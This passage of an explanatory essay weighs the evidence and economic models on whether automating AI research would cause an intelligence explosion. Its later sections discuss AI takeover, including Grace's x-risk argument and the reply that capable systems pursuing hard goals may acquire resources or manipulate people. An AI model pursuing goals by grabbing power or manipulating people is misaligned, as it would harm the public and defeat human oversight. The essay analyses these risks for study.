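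Their estimates of r start from work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The best data are for computer vision, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Few fields have enough data for such estimates, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls detailed records of software progress over time "the exception rather than the rule".

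Forethought then adjusts these figures, which leave out new abilities and any improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools. Either might double r, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more compute for experiments. Adjusting for fixed hardware lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, so the threshold is well inside the range.

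The evidence has other weaknesses:

- Existing estimates mostly measure the cost of training a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how similar the returns are.
- Researchers are hard to count. A narrow definition of the field misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, and a broad one includes people whose work did not.
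- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of innovations that work best at large scale. AI researchers with fixed compute might then find few new gains of that second kind.

Estimates for language models, which matter most here, do not settle the question either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that lie on both sides of 1, and it calls the measurements of effort and progress very imperfect. The historical record makes acceleration plausible, but a modest error in either direction could change the answer.

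### How fast and how far

Even if we knew r reliably, we could not work out from it how fast research would go on the first day of full automation, or when it would run out of improvements to find. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden add both to the model, along with a term for the compute that experiments need. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour by 900. They then run many simulations with different guesses for the unknowns.

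The first guess is the initial speedup in software progress, which they put between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The estimate is far below 900 because experiments still take compute and large teams get in each other's way. Part of the evidence is a survey of five researchers, who estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times.

The second guess is r, with a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The calculation starts with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and doubles it to 2.8, because training that needs less compute also lets a company build a more capable model. Improvements after training raise it to 4. It then falls to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because software would by then be closer to its limits.

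The third guess is the distance to those limits, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computing operations and suppose that the first fully capable AI researcher will take 10^28 to train, so matching the efficiency of human learning would by itself give a 10,000-fold gain. They also list ways learning could be more efficient than in the human brain and guess how large each gain could be. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit, so every explosion eventually slows down.

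Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Compressing thirty years into one would require a far larger gain or a new kind of AI. They describe the results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement" and put little faith in the exact figures.

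The first of those conclusions depends little on acceleration. At their median guesses, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last, a much smaller reduction than in the worked example, because they think extra researchers add much less than λ = 1 implies. But even without acceleration, research that ran at a steady eight times its usual speed for a year would produce eight years of software progress. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, that equals four years of overall progress. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 could therefore accept most of the three-year forecast. The ten-year forecast is harder to reach unless returns stay high and limits are far away.

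Even a loop that is slowing down could produce fast progress for a while. In one example from Forethought's first report, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Why the loop cannot reach infinity by itself

In the worked example with r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 41 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software efficiency would be infinite by then. More elaborate models behave the same way. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes several linked fields of research and lets economic growth pay for more research. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent of research in the other fields automated, its simulation reaches a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within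 six years.

Few people, if any, expect that to happen in reality. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the infinity comes from the equations' simplifying assumption that every tiny improvement helps with the next one instantly. Actual AI systems improve in rounds. A person or an AI system has to design a change, train or modify a model, and put it to work before the model can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

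Infinite growth in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for all the rounds to fit into a finite period. Suppose every round takes a year and A squares itself each time, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. The time A takes to double shrinks towards zero, but A is still finite after any number of years. Halving the generation time each round would be fast enough, because one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their sum has no limit.

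The gain per round matters much less than how quickly the rounds shorten. If they shorten quickly enough, A keeps accelerating even when each round adds the same amount, as long as nothing caps A.

Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, in seconds, but that covers only a small part of what makes AI better. Designing a better main training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. (Eth and Davidson had already suggested that developers could spend some of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs, but they did not expect this to continue forever.)

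He finds it plausible that an explosion would have phases. Progress would speed up while automation shortened the rounds. Once they could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and later it would level off. Growth that is faster than exponential but never heads for infinity would then be the normal case, although it is almost impossible in the usual equations.

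This corrects the mathematics of the proponents' argument but leaves most of their concern intact. An intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, in which capabilities become infinite, becomes much harder to achieve, but capabilities don't have to become infinite to rise rapidly far beyond human level. He points out that research running ten times as fast would produce ten years of progress every year without any further acceleration.

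The correction also means that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out growth toward infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Ord would still count strong returns today as some evidence for an explosion and weak returns as some evidence against it. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

These models describe the speed of research and do not include an AI takeover. The value of r would be the same whether the AI researchers were loyal or treacherous. Ord argues that a fast loop would still make takeover more likely because it could outpace safety research, widen the gap between the leading AI system and its rivals, and let a single misaligned system corrupt all its successors.

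Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions another convenient assumption, that there is always a use for more researchers. In the usual equation, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress, even if each adds less than the one before. But some steps have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Adding researchers also would not help if each computation in an AI experiment depends on the last one, or if a million AI researchers all have the same idea.

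Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully go on at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the ceiling over time. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the earlier result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In his model, an r above 1 thus no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI systems can share code and results without years of training, so the switch from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal at once, though he notes that it would not remove the ceiling.

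### Three links in the loop

The simple model begins on the day that AI can do all of the research. To find out whether the loop is already close to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues divide it into three links:

1. How much software efficiency improves when research effort rises. This is r.
2. How much research effort effectively rises when AI systems become more capable.
3. How much more capable AI systems become when software efficiency improves.

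They multiply the strengths of the three links. If the product is above 1, a gain in efficiency leads to a larger gain the next time round the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself. The simple model also has all three links, but it assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research labour, which in effect sets the product of the last two links to exactly 1.

For the first link they use a value of 1, since both software efficiency and research effort have been roughly tripling every year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. In their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort in turn, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

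The economists know least about the second link. They estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, a figure the economists consider very likely too high. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so even a fourfold increase works out to only about 9 per cent more productivity per point. At 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. By their estimates, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

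That conclusion is sensitive to the first link. Published estimates of annual improvement in software efficiency include 2.5-fold for the main training of the largest models and tenfold for the whole development process. Using 2.5 instead of 3 raises the threshold to about 18 per cent per point, while using 10 lowers it to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. The threshold also depends on how research effort is counted. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than the older data suggest, which would raise the threshold.

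The economists cannot rule out a long acceleration, partly because the second link is probably getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither of those early models was much use to them. Their calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute and data, and this adds a second feedback loop.

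People who make this case also take the possible bottlenecks seriously. Progress might require more data or compute, or AI systems might use up the easy improvements and then stall. The evidence on compute is especially unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that extra labour can make up for scarce compute under one model of research but not under another. In their note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

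Crossing the threshold would not necessarily mean staying above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of the process until the parts it cannot improve limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half the maximum speed the hardware allows, no researcher, however intelligent, can make it more than twice as fast.

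### Guesses and measurements

The overconfidence explanation doesn't fit the people who built these models well. Most of them are economists, Ord is a philosopher, and the central idea of their equation is that discoveries get harder. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments to r also leave it slightly below their starting figure, which would be surprising if they had wanted to make an explosion look likely. Still, the models rely on engineers' judgements at several points, and a person impressed by software might accept some of the assumptions too easily.

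The most important assumption is full automation. The model's L rises in step with A only if AI can do everything researchers do, including choosing which questions are worth asking, and people easily underestimate the parts of a job that nobody has written down. The assumed initial speed-up relies partly on researchers imagining a workforce 900 times larger than their own, and they may overestimate how much of their progress comes from thinking compared with waiting for results.

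Forethought also expects very capable AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute, for example by learning from small experiments. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson go further and suggest that AI researchers might abandon today's compute-intensive training methods altogether, but their main reason is that the researchers would be clever.

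The estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits is the least secure of all. Forethought calculates it by multiplying several possible improvements on human learning, including a factor of 3 to 300 for better teaching material. Nobody can check such a figure until somebody has achieved it. Overestimating what designers can do would raise the figure and make an intelligence explosion look longer and larger than it could be.

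Other parts of the argument can be measured now. AI companies know how much compute they used to train their models and how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish these figures, which would give a much better estimate of r than data on computer vision. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

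Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed time to work on it. The assumption that more AI researchers mean faster research would be doubtful if a thousand agents made hardly more progress than a hundred. If progress kept rising with the size of the group, one of the sceptics' better objections would fail.

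## The case that the acceleration would run out

The growth model already accounts for discoveries getting harder to make, which is a common objection to recursive self-improvement. Proponents and sceptics disagree about how quickly they get harder, and about whether a laboratory could find enough useful work for a vastly larger AI workforce. Both disputes are about whether acceleration would sustain itself, so the sceptics' arguments give reason to expect a lower risk of AI takeover only to the extent that a takeover would need an intelligence explosion first.

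### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow both very fast and for very long. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Many things accelerate only for a while. World population growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, although a famous model from 1960 implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

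Thorstad therefore puts the burden of proof on proponents. He argues that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability, which should stay low until there is strong evidence that rapid growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. It is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible.

The burden of proof depends on the claim. It is very heavy for Bostrom's curve, but much lighter for Davidson and Houlden's forecast that a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, which could happen with little or no acceleration. Thorstad says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. But he also writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and a burden of proof cannot establish that. If the proponents' arguments fail, the hypothesis is as probable as it was before they were made,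 so Thorstad has to show from his other reasons that this probability was low.

Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by observing that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that Chalmers has picked a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. This is a good reply to Chalmers, but it does not affect the estimates of r, which draw on years of records from several fields.

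Thorstad's main evidence is that research gets less productive over time. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years only by spending far more on research. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

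The semiconductor example supports the proponents' case. If research effort rose eighteenfold, it doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Output therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, giving an r of about 5, and acceleration needs only an r above 1. Progress in chips did not explode, because better chips did not do the research and companies had to keep hiring people and buying equipment. Falling research productivity is compatible with acceleration if the improving technology also supplies the extra researchers. Drug discovery is a more discouraging precedent, and nobody knows whether AI software will resemble it or semiconductors.

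Thorstad's argument from physical limits is hard to dispute in the long run. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions. But these limits affect a forecast only if they are close. A software explosion would not need better chips at first, and *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that if software stalled, AI could still accelerate progress by designing better chips and building more of them. It estimates that effective computing could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. Acceleration through chip design and production would start more gradually than a software explosion, because it requires building factories.

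His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This holds for chess and Go ratings, weather prediction, protein folding and models of oil reserves. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad can fairly ask which scale is right for intelligence. Proponents can avoid the question by measuring how much more research gets done with AI. Cunningham and colleagues put capabilities on a numerical scale, but changing the scale would not change their estimate of the loop's strength,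 because the change's effects on two of the links cancel out.

A blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives a mathematical version of Thorstad's worry. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, then after a time T it will have grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The author, who has studied computational complexity, finds it plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, and concludes that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably".

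In the growth model with λ = 1, growth that slow corresponds to an r of about 0.5. That is the bottom of the range in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, so the evidence makes such slow growth look unlikely but does not rule it out.

### Problems that no intelligence could solve

A more ambitious objection is that no amount of intelligence could solve some problems, because every method takes too long. The usual example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions. Each condition names three statements or their opposites, at least one of which must be true. The task is to find out whether the statements can be marked true or false in a way that satisfies every condition. With n statements there are 2^n combinations, so trying them all is hopeless even for n = 100.

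The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Theorists used it, and a stronger version, to argue that many other problems are hard. If designing better AI involved such problems, extra intelligence might soon yield almost no further improvement.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that one of its Claude models had found ten days before OpenAI's release. The stronger version of the hypothesis is also false, so arguments that rely on either version to show that a task needs exponential time no longer hold.

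There are still other reasons to think some problems are hard. The New York Times notes in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open. If the answer is no, 3-SAT is still hard in an important sense. Even a method that beats exponential time can be useless in practice. A hypothetical method that took 2^(n/log n) steps, for example, would need about 10^30 steps for n = 1,000. Some proofs of difficulty also never relied on the hypothesis. For instance, no program can play perfect chess on boards of every size in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size.

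The objection from computational hardness fails mainly because nobody has shown that designing the next model requires solving an intractable problem. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst cases, whereas a laboratory needs only a training method that is better than its last one. Human researchers face the same mathematical limits and have improved AI anyway.

These results also weaken another of Thorstad's arguments. He suggests that long-studied algorithms may already be close to the best possible, which would leave AI researchers little to find. But 3-SAT is one of the most studied problems in computer science, and AI systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic found fundamentally faster methods for it. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that Claude found the core of its method with no human input. Decades of human effort are therefore weaker evidence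 of a nearby limit than they seemed. However, this is only one case, from a field where a computer can check the answer, and methods for training AI may have less room for improvement.

### Lossy self-improvement

Thorstad and Lambert both worry about the parts of research that AI cannot speed up. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, shows how much they matter. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

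overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does nine-tenths of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up would still transform AI research, and the share of the work that AI can do may rise. If AI could do 99 per cent of it, the maximum speed-up would be a hundredfold. But for research to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more and more of the remaining work, and the last parts may be the hardest to automate.

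In his essay on "lossy self-improvement" for Interconnects, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to absorb more of the gain as laboratories add agents and compute. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

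Narrow targets are one source of friction. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. But a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. Lambert thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measures at once. He says that over 90 per cent of the challenge in the last stages of training lies in getting the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

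The comparison with AutoML is weak because AutoML could not read a paper, write code or suggest a new kind of experiment. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but doubts that they will produce the new approaches needed for the next big advance. Since he wrote, AI has produced results in mathematics that make it harder to say that models cannot discover anything new, but these results don't show that models can judge which direction in AI research is worth a year of a laboratory's compute.

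Repetition also reduces the gain from adding agents. Lambert points out that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and that some people can make good use of 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. And the agents are so alike that they tend to propose the same solutions. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is also sceptical about large groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

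By September, laboratories were running many more agents than that. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are using thousands at once and calls them "fairly productive". So an organisation can use more agents than his example of one researcher might suggest. But he does not say how much the last thousand agents added, and his argument depends on that figure. Copies of one model could also be less alike than they look if a laboratory gave them different information, instructions and past results.

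Lambert's remaining friction is political. He argues that however good the models become, people will decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and they are unlikely to give it all to AI systems to run experiments from start to finish. This is his only argument that bears directly on takeover as well as RSI, because it implies that people would keep control of something a runaway system needs. But this limit depends on people's choices, and a company that believed its rivals were delegating more to AI might do the same.

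### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, it would still have to test ideas by training models, and the available compute would limit the number of tests. Whether compute would become a bottleneck depends on how many experiments the AI could avoid through better thinking, for example by choosing them more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is based on how far companies shift between inputs when relative prices change. If it is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research, however many researchers there are. The table shows the effect of a 900-fold rise in labour, as in Davidson and Houlden's example, if compute stays the same and both inputs have equal weight at the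 start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 300-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | just under twofold |
| 0 | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses company data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this pattern they estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

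They then change one assumption and count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These are training runs almost as large as those for the leading models. They may be the better measure because, as the leading models grow, a realistic test of a new idea may need a larger model too. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive even as each unit of compute got cheaper. With this change, the estimate falls to −0.10. This elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra thinkers would add almost nothing without extra experiments.

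Whitfill and Wu cannot say which version is right. They report that the contrast holds when they drop the early years, leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind's data. The second estimate does stay near zero or below, but the first is less stable. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculate compute prices differently.

A bigger problem with the data is that the companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run constant, although that number is one of the two inputs Whitfill and Wu are studying. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent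 of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the true proportion shifted over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

If the second version is right, a software-only explosion becomes very unlikely. With an elasticity below 1, it could happen only if new ideas made further ideas so much easier to find that human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

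Proponents could reply that AI might be much better than people at predicting how large models will behave from tests on small ones. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same computers. The calculations treat this ability as fixed. For acceleration to continue, the ability would have to keep improving, and data from years when people did the research cannot show whether it would.

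### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Today's loop includes people who choose the goals, select the data and decide whether a result counts as an improvement. To remove them, a company needs an automatic signal to replace human judgement at each step. Good signals exist for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and training on them accounts for much of the recent progress in both. Salvaggio doubts that equally good signals exist for the rest of AI research.

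Salvaggio thinks AI agents need variety from outside to keep improving, because agents with the same training tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound collapses into noise. As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design, run and evaluate their own studies, and the researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering well, but they did not use feedback or start again when an approach had plainly failed.

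This is good evidence that the self-improvement loop isn't closed now, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because developers are trying to train the skills that the agents lacked.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers as a proponent in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but cannot edit his podcast's videos. But he thinks AI research is unusually easy to score, because developers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on pre-1700 writing can work out general relativity. Better learning methods also tend to help with many tasks at once. The transformer, for example, was originally a way to improve translation and is now the design behind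 today's language models.

One of Patel's listeners objected that choosing a measure is most of the work, since a model can raise its score without gaining the ability the score is meant to track. Patel's list only partly answers this. A test of general relativity would be hard to game but would give a laboratory very little guidance from week to week. Prediction of unseen text gives constant guidance, but Lambert considers it a poor measure of usefulness.

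Patel has a more specific reply about data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which Patel calls ordinary work for machine-learning researchers. If he is right, AI that can do those researchers' jobs could improve the data too. But the finding covers only public data from the first stage of training, and companies also buy data from specialist suppliers.

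Whether the "self" in self-improvement includes people matters less for acceleration than Salvaggio implies, because research in a laboratory full of people could still accelerate for a time. The distinction becomes important later, when a shortage of human labor limits the pace of research. If people's work of choosing goals and judging results took a twentieth of all research time and nobody could speed it up, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at a factor of 20.

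*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) makes a more useful distinction between an AI agent and its "improver", which is whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to the agent. An agent can get better every month while its improver stays the same, and a company would then see steady progress without recursion. A test for recursion would therefore measure whether each new version finds larger improvements than the last did under the same conditions, which higher scores on ordinary tasks cannot show.

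### Naam's estimate

The loop's overall strength should reflect all these frictions. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues from the best available data that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too.

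The economists' own rough figures give a much smaller gap. They put the productivity gain at about 9 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against a threshold of 15 per cent, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to reach it.

Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times implies that each point makes researchers 1.5 to 3 per cent more productive. The 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025 would then make them about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would mean that the loop had to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if people greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

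The economists also describe a way to estimate how much improvements in AI raise research effort without relying on self-reported productivity. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the current one. They put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, using older studies. If running AI takes 10 per cent of research spending, each point on the index raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent, which gives Naam's range. If it takes 50 per cent, each point raises research effort by 7.5 to 15 per cent, and the gap shrinks to a factor of between one and two.

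Companies do not publish this share, and at OpenAI it has probably risen fast. A higher share would strengthen the loop but also raise the threshold, so an estimate for September 2026 could soon be too high or too low.

A point gained on the index in 2026 may help researchers more or less than a point gained in 2023. If later points help more, steady progress on the index could hide a strengthening feedback loop. The index could also exaggerate how much more useful models have become if they improve mainly on tests that resemble their training.

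Naam makes the second point with company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). METR measures AI systems by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can complete. Naam used the index to extrapolate this measure to the leading models of September 2026, and got 26.7 hours for tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

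These figures are a strong reason not to treat test results as forecasts of what AI can do in a laboratory. They are weaker evidence of how strong the loop is, which depends on how much more research gets done each time the models improve. An agent that can be trusted alone for only 12 minutes may still save a researcher hours if thousands of copies work on small, easily checked tasks.

Naam also lists objections to his own comparison. The index may not be the best measure, some of the tasks employees gave the AI may have been impossible, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data. He says little about Anthropic because it has not released comparable figures, and METR's report that AI is speeding up research there appeared only in November, after his first estimate.

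## Whether more capable AI could and would take control

The case for AI takeover also depends on premises about what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, however the dispute about the research loop is resolved.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pieced the argument together from conversations with people who worry about AI, and then listed the gaps she saw in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) In outline, it runs:

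1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to pursue goals.
2. The outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. Enough systems with such goals could take control of the future from people, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Recursive self-improvement appears only in the last step of the argument, as one way a system might become powerful enough to take control quickly. The slow route does not require it.

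Newport thinks that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, and so rejects the argument before the question of their goals arises. Grace supposes that people do build them and asks what would follow.

### Goals without ambition

One reason to expect AI systems with goals is that customers will pay for systems that can achieve a given objective. Training may also produce systems with goals even when nobody intends it. Finally, according to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent preferences works against itself and so has a reason to become more consistent.

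Grace doubts that these reasons support the dangerous kind of goal-seeking. A utility maximiser always takes the action it expects to score best on one fixed measure of outcomes, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect its score. But a thermostat also pursues a goal in some sense, and a huge collection of if-then rules could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a new way to do it. She calls systems like this "weak pseudo-agents". One of them might make clever plans to raise Walmart's profits without ever considering manipulating everybody's brains. Customers may prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unexpected ways.

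Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the risk depends on how hard the objective is. A system can drive a car across town by familiar methods. But people will also want things that all of humanity has failed to achieve, such as preventing every disease, and a system that reliably achieves those has to find methods nobody has thought of. They expect most of these methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also keeps making objectives harder. For example, once both parties in an election have a good AI system for placing advertisements, each needs a better one to win.

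The argument gives good reason to think that customers won't be satisfied with AI that only follows rules, but weaker reason to think that an AI that finds new ways to reach its goals will find dangerous ones. Claude's faster method for 3-SAT, for instance, was new mathematics, and power over people would not have helped Claude find it. But power does help with running a company or winning a war, and people want AI for those things too.

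Even a determined AI might not attempt takeover if the effort outweighed the benefit. Grace says that controlling the universe would help her find good romance, but she doesn't consider it because it would take enormous effort. She adds that a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to use that time gathering resources. Jenner and Treutlein answer that an AI able to take over within a year might find it worthwhile even for goals only a few years away. Much therefore depends on how easy takeover would be, since an easier takeover would be worthwhile for more goals.

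### Small errors and large ones

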